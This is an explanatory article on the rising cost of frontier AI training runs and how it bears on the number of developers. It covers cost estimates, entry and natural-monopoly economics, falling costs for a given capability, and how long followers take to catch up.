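# Rising AI training costs and the number of developers who can reach the frontier

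## What a frontier training run costs and what it means to reach the frontier

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These models write text and software, interpret images and operate computers. Training a frontier model has become several times more expensive each year since the mid-2010s, while matching any given level of capability has become much cheaper. Analysts disagree about whether the two trends together limit frontier development to a few firms and states.

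A model of this kind is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. Most of the work has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict very large collections of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the model for use, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. The final training run is the one that produces the released model, as distinct from the experiments that precede it.

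Compute means computing power used for AI. Researchers measure a single run in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) and usually measure a fleet of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

Training is a fixed cost that the developer pays once, no matter how many customers it serves. A firm with a hundred million users can therefore spread that cost over far more people than a firm with a hundred thousand. The total cost of running the finished model for customers (inference) rises with each request. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that others can download and run them, while others keep the parameters private and sell access.

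### Measuring the frontier

Here the frontier is the highest level of general capability that any model has reached at a given date, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or very near that level. Capability is hard to measure on one scale because a test that separates one year's models is often too easy for the next year's. To address this, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, publishes a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, and compares their difficulty using the results of models that took several of them.

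The statistics come from educational testing, where pupils may sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores change around that point. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4, Epoch expects a model at 140 to score 25% and a model at 150 to score 72%. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them. Because the calculation uses only benchmark scores, and not compute or cost, the index is useful for checking how capability relates to spending.

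Studies of cost often use "frontier" in another sense. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. The largest training runs have usually, but not always, produced the best models, and GPT-5 does not fit this pattern neatly.

### Estimating the cost of a run

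Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so Cottier and colleagues estimated it from the hardware. They added up the purchase price of the chips, the rest of the servers, and the networking between them. Because the chips remain useful after the run, the researchers counted only the value that the hardware lost while it was in use.

Their estimate of that loss comes from the pace of improvement in chips. Performance per dollar was rising by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip one year old is worth about 72% of its original price. For the run itself they used a straight-line approximation:

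cost of hardware ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours used / 8,760) × 0.32

8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. If a new $100 million cluster trains one model for 90 days, about a quarter of a year, the charge is roughly $8 million. Electricity is an additional cost, calculated by multiplying chip-hours by the power each chip draws, the overhead for cooling and power distribution, and the price per kilowatt-hour.

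A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud provider, and gives figures about twice as high on average. Large developers usually own their hardware or have private rental agreements, so public rental prices are a poor guide to what they pay. But the two methods give similar growth rates, which matter more in the long run. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 on the hardware method (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9, from 41 models) and 2.5 times a year on the rental method.

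Estimated growth in training costs is faster over a shorter period. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, gives Epoch AI's two rates as 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020. Over five years, the lower rate compounds to a factor of about 80 and the higher one to more than 500. A rough check favours the higher rate for recent language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in their training compute at 5 times a year since 2020, and performance per dollar has improved by roughly 1.4 to 1.5 times a year. Dividing the compute growth by the improvement in performance per dollar gives cost growth of about 3.5 times a year.

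A few entries from Epoch AI's table of training costs show what this has meant in dollars.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of final run (2023 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million |
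| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million |

Gemini 1.0 Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 but cost less to train. Google used chips of its own design, which cost it less than buying other accelerators would have, so the same training run can cost different firms quite different amounts. The cost of Google's chips is an estimate because Google does not sell them.

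Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, starting from GPT-4's $40 million and assuming growth of 2.4 times a year. Grok 4 cost more than that trend predicted. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost grew by almost exactly three times a year, which is between Epoch's two rates. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no reason to think the $1 billion projection is too high.

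Buying the hardware outright takes far more money upfront. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the amount they counted toward the training run. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips, which it describes as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. A developer can avoid that outlay by renting, as OpenAI did in 2024, when it owned no significant amount of AI compute. Renting requires that someone else has built the cluster and is willing to rent it out.

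### Why the final run understates the price of entry

No frontier developer knows in advance exactly which model to train, so developers pay for more than the final training run. They also pay for earlier work, including small-scale trials of new methods, synthetic training data, failed runs and models they never release.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much this adds. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research and development compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the two companies' final runs from the compute behind their released models, assuming a delay of one quarter between spending and release. They compared the results with an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI.

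| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The estimated shares of spending that went to final runs are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending is a guess at the cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to about 12%. OpenAI's total comes from press reports of documents it showed investors before the year ended. For OpenAI's largest run of the period, GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Neither extreme is likely, but the range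 is wide enough to make any single figure uncertain. The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, final runs account for a minority of the spending at all three companies. The gap between final-run and total spending is much larger than Cottier and colleagues assumed. They put the compute for a model's whole development at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, based largely on evidence from models of GPT-3's generation. Part of the difference arises because a company's research budget also pays for basic research and for models it never releases. The company budget is the more daunting figure for a would-be entrant, because a firm has to keep spending at that level to stay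 at the frontier.

Research staff are another large cost. For four models, including GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of total development cost, including equity, while computing hardware made up 47% to 64% and energy only 2% to 6%. R&D compute is also the largest single item in more recent company accounts. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its $9.7 billion in expenses on R&D compute in 2025.

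### GPT-5 and the uneven rise of compute

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

The explanation is post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New post-training techniques then produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch estimated that these techniques could cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer replaces $200 million of pre-training with $20 million and keeps post-training at $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques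 to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and data than it had, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

GPT-5, the better model, had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, but it may not have cost less to develop. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch thought GPT-5 likely took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included. Savings on the final run can fund more research. Epoch also expected the dip to be temporary because post-training would soon be large enough to affect the whole budget, and it expected that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

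### How little developers disclose about 2026 models

That forecast is difficult to check because public data has become scarcer. Epoch AI's cost table ends with Grok 4, from July 2025, and includes no models released in 2026. Its research summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Larger runs may well have taken place since, but if so, outsiders lack the details to estimate them.

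OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to a United Nations University summary of Stanford's AI Index. The *AI Index Report 2026* itself found that transparency about foundation models, the large general models that others build on, fell in 2025 after improving the year before.

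The remaining estimates are mostly broad ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives a similar figure for the 2026 generation and $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027, based partly on a consultancy's projections. More is known about company budgets than about the cost of any one model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, though that sum covers serving customers as well as research.

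### Setting the frontier, matching it and controlling the market

People who argue about concentration often treat three questions as one: who can set the frontier, who can match it later, and who controls the market for AI services. A cost figure may be enough to answer one of these questions but have little bearing on the others.

To set the frontier, a developer has to build a model more capable than any before it and pay for all the exploration involved, including the ideas that fail. The relevant cost is its research budget, which is billions of dollars a year at OpenAI and Anthropic. The frontier also keeps advancing, by 14 points a year on Epoch's index since September 2024.

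A follower matches frontier results later, usually with less compute, and the delay is called the lag. Followers can read published research and avoid approaches that have already failed. Some also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The relevant cost for followers is that of a fixed capability, meaning the cost, at a given date, of training a model to a specified level of performance that stays the same over time. More models pass any fixed threshold as time goes on. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch's extrapolation gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Having 30 developers or models past that threshold would not mean that all 30 could have reached it first.

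Control of the market depends on customers, distribution and chips as well as model quality. In 2024 OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres, while Microsoft licensed those models to sell through its own products. SpaceX now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own. The largest owners of clouds and data centres, known as hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. A hyperscaler can earn a great deal from AI without having the best model, and a developer with the best model may depend on a hyperscaler for its chips.

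Serious arguments support four views of how rising training costs will affect access to frontier AI. One is that rising fixed costs will leave room for only a few frontier developers, because few organisations can raise the money and fewer still can earn it back. Others think access will widen, because the cost of reaching a given capability is falling so fast that many developers will soon be able to afford what only the leaders can do today. A third view is that followers can stay close behind the frontier with far less computing power by learning from what the leaders have already tried. Finally, some expect open-weight releases to offset the concentration of training by making strong models available to people who could never have paid to train them.

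## The case that rising costs leave room for only a few developers

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly.

Their argument starts with the money a developer must spend before it has anything to sell, mainly on computing power, data and researchers. They cited an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4. (Epoch AI's lower figure of $40 million counts only hardware and electricity for the final run.) Adapting the finished model to a particular customer costs much less, partly because the customer often supplies the data, such as a hospital's records of how it treats patients. Answering a single query costs very little.

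The average cost of a query falls as the number of queries rises. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and one cent per query to run. At 10 billion queries the average cost is 11 cents, and at a trillion queries it is 1.1 cents. A newcomer with few customers can't match a larger firm's price without losing money.

Vipra and Korinek also pointed to economies of scope, where one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in software, so a developer that has paid for training can enter many lines of business at little extra cost. They expected early entrants to be hard to dislodge. Most of the people who know how to build frontier models already work for the leaders and would want a large raise to join a company that is behind. Cloud providers had committed computing capacity through exclusive or preferential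 contracts, and developers had begun to keep their methods secret.

Vipra and Korinek applied this conclusion only to the frontier. Behind it, where talent and chips are easier to find, they expected intense competition.

The definition of natural monopoly makes the claim sound stronger than it is. If development costs F and each unit costs c to supply, one firm can supply Q units for F + cQ, while two firms would spend 2F + cQ. One firm is always cheaper, however small F is. This shows that a second developer duplicates some spending, but not whether it could earn enough to stay in business. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, note that airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs and low marginal costs, but neither industry turned out to be a natural monopoly.

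They also compare AI to a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build another as cheaply as the first firm could. The comparison works for data centres but not for training, because a developer that runs out of serving capacity can copy its model onto more chips without training it again.

In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) drew up general criteria for natural monopoly and adapted them to the way developers produce foundation models. They then applied the criteria to the existing market for pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. This is better than inferring monopoly from high fixed costs alone, but an assessment of the market in 2024 can't show where rising costs will lead. Goldstein and Salib point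 out that the report came before the Chinese developer DeepSeek released cheap, capable models and before the shift to reasoning models.

### Whether a better method can make up for a smaller budget

People who expect concentration doubt that a newcomer with less money could keep a lead gained from a better idea. A method that gets good results from little compute will usually get better results from a lot of it, and the incumbents already have a lot. One estimate from this side of the debate is that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus, the scale leading developers were due to reach in 2026, costs about $45 billion and takes one to two years to build. Even an inventor with a national government's budget would have to wait for the hardware, and by then the incumbents could have copied the method and run it at a larger scale.

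Reasoning models are the main example. OpenAI introduced them with o1 in late 2024, and other developers, including DeepSeek, built their own within months. The developers with the most compute then gained the most from the technique.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of their earlier paper, that a developer whose internal models are better at programming can use them to build the next model faster. This lets the leader pull further ahead, as long as further progress doesn't become harder too quickly.

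Google's history counts against this argument. In 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the company had more money and computing infrastructure than any start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it, as Goldstein and Salib point out. An incumbent can be slow to see the value of a method, even one it invented. But OpenAI and Anthropic also raised large sums and got their computing power from cloud companies, at a time when a leading training run cost tens of millions of dollars. Their success gives little reason to think that a newcomer could now reach the frontier without large amounts of compute.

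### How many developers a market can support

A standard economic model of entry gives a way to count the survivors. Firms first decide whether to pay a fixed cost, and those that pay it then compete for customers. Duvall and Ford (2001), in *Changing Industry Structure*, a paper on telecommunications, use a version in which customers spend a total of S a year whatever the price. N identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to sell while taking its rivals' output as given. Economists call this Cournot competition. If each unit costs c to supply, the price settles at

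price = c × N / (N − 1)

At that price, a fraction 1/N of every dollar of sales is left after running costs. Each firm also makes 1/N of the sales, so its yearly profit before fixed costs is

(S / N) × (1 / N) = S / N²

Firms enter as long as this covers the yearly fixed cost F. Setting S/N² equal to F gives the number that can survive:

N = √(S / F), rounded down

Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year. These numbers are illustrative, although OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025 was close to $10 billion. Customer spending is 20 times the cost per developer, and the square root of 20 is about 4.5, so four firms survive.

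| Number of firms | Profit per firm before fixed cost | Profit per firm after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| 3 | $22.2 billion | $12.2 billion |
| 4 | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 5 | $8 billion | −$2 billion |
| 6 | $5.6 billion | −$4.4 billion |

Profit falls quickly because each new entrant takes some of the sales and also pushes down the price, so only a very large market can support many firms. With the same fixed cost, ten developers would need customers to spend $1 trillion a year.

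In the formula, rising training costs also reduce the number of firms only if they rise faster than customer spending. If S and F both triple, there is still room for four firms. If F triples in a year while S only doubles, there is room for three, and another year of the same growth leaves room for two. If S triples while F doubles, there is room for five.

Korinek and Vipra changed their assessment for much the same reason. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and Korinek and Vipra called the competition fierce. They still thought growing investment requirements reduced the number of developers a market of a given size could support. But the market was growing too, and they were unsure whether it would grow faster than the investment requirements. In the abstract of the published version (Korinek and Vipra, 2025),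 they still warn of a possible tendency towards natural monopolies in the future.

The fixed cost in this model is the full yearly cost of staying at the frontier, which may grow more slowly than the cost of a single training run. OpenAI's research compute budget was due to grow by a factor of only 1.8 between 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier runs grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. This is weak evidence because it covers one company over one year, but it suggests that using the cost trend for single runs in this argument may overstate how quickly the room for developers is shrinking.

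The result also depends on how hard firms compete on price. If they sell identical products and keep undercutting each other, the price falls to the running cost even with only two firms. Neither can then recover its fixed cost, so a second firm that foresees this stays out. Duvall and Ford represent the cases in between with a number that runs from 1 for Cournot competition to 0 for this price war, and they multiply S/N² by it to get the profit per firm. When the number is one half, the example supports three firms instead of four.

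So low prices are ambiguous evidence about concentration. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought that the leading developers barely covered their running costs and that competition looked close to a price war. Low prices benefit customers and can suggest a competitive market, but in the entry model, fiercer price competition means that fewer developers can recover what they spent on training.

The exact count deserves little weight because it depends on assuming identical firms and a particular kind of demand. The general pattern, that profit per firm falls as the number of firms rises, is more reliable. Polo (2019) surveys such models in *Entry games and free entry equilibria* and finds that the pattern holds under very general conditions, including when firms' products differ.

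### Why a larger market may not bring in more developers

The entry model takes the fixed cost as given, like the price of the smallest workable factory, but AI developers choose how much to spend on training. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton called a cost of entry exogenous when technology sets it. A growing market then makes room for more firms. He called the cost endogenous when firms can choose to spend more on research or advertising to make buyers prefer their product, which gives them a reason to spend more as the market grows.

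Suppose twenty small firms with modest research budgets share a market. One of them could spend ten times as much as the others, build a clearly better product and take a large part of the sales. The extra sales would repay the extra spending only if the market were large enough, and then the other firms would have to match the spending or leave. Market growth then funds bigger budgets, and the number of firms can stop rising however large the market becomes.

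If competition pushes each developer to spend 5% of what all customers spend, then S/F in the entry formula is always 20, and there is room for four firms whether the market is worth $200 billion or $2 trillion.

Some evidence from other industries supports Sutton's theory. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared markets with the two kinds of cost and found support for most of his predictions. Minimum concentration was higher where firms chose their own spending on advertising and R&D, and it fell more slowly as those markets grew.

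Training resembles the endogenous case. No technical threshold fixes the size of a frontier run. Researchers have found that performance improves predictably as developers add compute, so a firm with more money can nearly always buy a somewhat better model. The improvement reaches every customer at once, which makes it worth more to a firm with more customers. Developers also behave as Sutton's theory predicts. OpenAI released seven updates to GPT-4 in less than twenty months, and Korinek and Vipra observed that it repeatedly released them shortly after a rival took first place on the leaderboard.

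If this description of AI is right, it is slightly misleading to say that rising costs cause concentration, because a large market in which buyers want the best product would produce both the high costs and the small number of firms. *The Biotechnology Sector*, a paper that applies Sutton's theory to genetically modified crops, similarly urges caution in interpreting a correlation between R&D spending and concentration. Under this description, cheaper chips also might not bring in more frontier developers, because the leaders could spend the savings on larger training runs or more experiments.

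Sutton's theory works only if extra spending wins enough customers. Goldstein and Salib doubt that it does, because doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute is almost as good, many customers will buy the cheaper one and the big spender won't capture the market. But a small gain in reliability may be worth a great deal to a company deciding whether a model can handle a week of engineering work unsupervised, even if it is worth little to someone drafting emails. Imitation is a bigger problem for the theory. If followers can match a better model within months, its developer has only those months to earn back the extra cost.

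### Demand, differentiation and outside money

Goldstein and Salib's most direct reply is that training is cheap compared with demand. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5, plus about $5 billion for serving users, with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. They argue that a market with such costs and revenue doesn't exclude competitors.

The calculation looks much worse when OpenAI's research budget is included. Epoch AI's projected $9 billion for research compute and the $5 billion for serving users come to $14 billion, more than the expected revenue, before OpenAI pays its staff. All these figures are rough. Goldstein and Salib accept that frontier developers lose money, but attribute this mostly to investment in research and growth rather than to past models failing to pay for themselves. They may well be right about past models, but a developer has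 to keep investing to stay at the frontier.

Another reply is that developers don't all sell the same thing. If some customers prefer one company's model for programming and others prefer a rival's for writing, each company can charge more without losing all its customers. Polo's survey includes a model in which a number between 0 and 1 measures how easily customers can substitute one product for another. With four firms, lowering that number from 0.9 to 0.5 makes each firm's profit about seven times as large, partly because customers who value variety buy more in total. With higher profits, more firms could cover the same fixed cost.

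It is harder to say whether AI models differ this much. In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra looked at a leaderboard on which users pick the better of two models' answers. The scores implied that OpenAI's top model would beat Google's about 55% of the time and Anthropic's about 58%, and the two concluded that the models were close substitutes. The scores can't quite establish that, since two models could split their comparisons evenly either because users can't tell them apart or because half the users strongly prefer each one. Economies of scope are a better reason for doubt. A general-purpose model can serve most specialised uses, and a company that does well in one of them gives its larger rivals a reason to train for it.

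Some developers also don't need to make a profit from AI. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could afford to give its Llama models away. A parent company like this can keep a developer going when customers alone would not. In the four-firm example, suppose a fifth developer enters whose work is worth an extra $4 billion a year to its parent's other businesses. Each of the five firms now earns $8 billion before fixed costs. After fixed costs, the newcomer gains $2 billion, including the benefit to its parent, while the other four lose $2 billion each. One of the four eventually leaves, so a single subsidy changes which firms survive but not how many. If every developer had the same $4 billion benefit, there would be room for five.

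Investors can also pay for losses, and have done so on a very large scale. Goldstein and Salib cite two funding rounds from February 2026, $110 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. They take the success of these start-ups as proof that newcomers can raise the money to challenge established companies. The rise of xAI supports their view. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023. Within 17 months, its Grok-2 model had reached the top three on the leaderboard used by Korinek and Vipra, who took this as a sign of how open the frontier was to anyone willing to spend enough.

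But investors want the money back. In the example, a fifth firm loses $2 billion a year. Its backers might accept that if they expect the market to grow enough for all five firms, which would break even once customers spent $250 billion a year. Or they may expect a rival to give up first, after which each of the four remaining firms would earn $2.5 billion a year. In that case, their money only delays the fall in the number of firms.

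Korinek and Vipra point out that digital platforms went through something similar in the early 2000s. Many companies entered and lost money for years, each hoping to end up dominant, and then most disappeared. Some AI developers have already dropped out. Microsoft and Nvidia had both invested in Inflection AI, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired its co-founders and most of its staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing at the frontier played an important part in all three.

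## The case that falling costs of a given capability widen access

The companies that gave up on frontier models had been paying to meet a standard that rose every year. Reaching a fixed level of capability is much easier. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of what renting the compute to train the original would have cost in 2020.

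The cost of a given capability falls because better chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Suppose that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute and better methods cut the compute needed to a third. Repeating last year's best run would then cost a little less than a quarter of its original price. A leading developer could keep the savings but usually wants a better model. If it also raises its budget 3.5 times, in line with the recent trend, its new run is equivalent to one about 15 times as large as last year's. The cost of the largest run can therefore keep rising while every earlier run becomes cheaper to repeat.

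### Who gains when training becomes cheaper

Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute:

performance = f(investment)

As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can afford it. This is called the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance, which is called the performance effect and benefits the leading developers too.

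Their example has a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic group with very little. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new capability would cost $300 million to train today, that this cost falls threefold a year, and that the three can spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million. The large investor reaches the capability after one year, the company 2.1 years later, and the academic group 2.1 years after that. By the time the company reaches it, the capability costs only $10 million to train, so the large investor can train something better with its $100 million.

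The biggest spender usually reaches a new capability first and may be its only supplier for a while. Pilz and colleagues expected many smaller companies to specialise in response. In 2023, some models that were much weaker than GPT-4 overall already beat it in niches such as finance and role-playing for entertainment.

The example assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from better methods and chips. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others, and some design their own chips. They also share less than they used to, and a better method kept secret benefits only its developer until it leaks or someone else discovers it.

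### How fast the cost of training falls

For some time the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. That figure came from data on language models between 2012 and 2023 and covered only pre-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a newer estimate with the method behind Epoch's capability index, which scores finished models and so also reflects better post-training. They assumed that

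capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share data and methods, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year.

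This estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly reduction, and the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, found a much faster decline. It tracked the least compute that had achieved each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For the median score, this minimum fell 16-fold a year. An average with weights chosen by judgement gave about 60-fold. MIRI's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

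The two estimates differ partly because they count different models. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, because a distilled model benefits from compute that someone else used. MIRI included them, since followers can learn from existing models. MIRI's choice seems better for judging who gets access.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, criticised MIRI's method in the comments. He argued that newer models are more likely to be tuned to popular benchmarks, which makes them look more efficient than they are, and that reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to use. Even when only the most reliable compute estimates were used, the yearly reduction ranged from 1.2-fold at one score to more than 19,000-fold at another. But Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. For the year to September 2026, he expected the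 compute needed for a particular score to fall about 13-fold, not far from MIRI's forecast of 20-fold.

Small developers may gain less than these averages suggest, because some improvements save a larger share of compute on larger runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, in which such improvements accounted for a factor of 2,700. Improvements that work equally well at any size therefore contributed a factor of only about 2.6 over the whole period. That figure is far below other estimates of efficiency progress, but it is a reason to doubt that a university lab gains as much from new methods as a company with a tenth of the leader's budget.

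### The price of using a model

Most people who want a capable model have no reason to train one, because they can pay a developer for access. The price of access has also fallen quickly.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on standard benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (the fragments of text that providers bill for) each model used by the lowest price available at the time. They then estimated how quickly the cost of achieving a given score fell among the best-value models.

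| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for the same score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result rests on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. Other studies, which looked at the price per token, have found larger drops. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that this price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025 at equal performance. But reasoning models use many more tokens per answer, so an answer can still be expensive when the price per token is low.

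Some of the fall in price may come from competition rather than better technology. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which probably sell for close to what they cost to run because any cloud company can host them. After allowing for cheaper chips, they found a remaining improvement of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

The price of using the best available model, by contrast, has risen. On the same three benchmarks, the cost of matching the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI test. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant, the best-value models improved only about half as fast on the science questions. The budget mattered much less in mathematics,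 where a ten-cent run could match what a one-dollar run had achieved about three months earlier.

Making AI cheaper to use spreads its benefits without adding to the number of frontier developers. Customers avoid the fixed cost of training, but providers still decide what to sell, to whom and at what price.

Running a model on one's own hardware avoids that dependence. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 small enough for such a card scored 53 on a general intelligence index in July 2025, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. The card's owner still needs someone else to train the model and give it away,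 because training takes far more computing power than one card can supply.

### How long a smaller budget takes to catch up

For an organisation that wants to train its own model, the rates above imply a delay that depends on its budget. Suppose the frontier run costs r times what the follower can spend, and the cost of repeating that run falls by a factor of g each year. If the follower's budget never changes, it has to wait until the cost has fallen by a factor of r:

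years to reach today's frontier = ln r / ln g

If the cost of a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer with a tenth of the frontier budget can afford that capability after ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, years. On these assumptions, a developer with $50 million could repeat Grok 4's $500 million run of July 2025 in about August 2027.

The wait is shorter if the follower's budget also grows. Let s be the factor by which both frontier and follower budgets grow each year:

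lag behind the frontier = ln r / ln (g × s)

If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, frontier budgets grow 3.5 times a year, and the follower always spends a tenth as much as the leader, the follower lags by ln 10 / ln 10.5 years, or about 12 months. After a year, the follower has 3.5 times as much money and matching the old frontier run costs a third as much, so its budget goes 10.5 times as far, just enough to cover the tenfold difference.

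Because these formulas use logarithms, even very large differences in spending produce fairly modest delays. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. The developer with a hundredth would wait 4.2 years if its budget stayed constant, or about two years if its budget grew as fast as the leader's.

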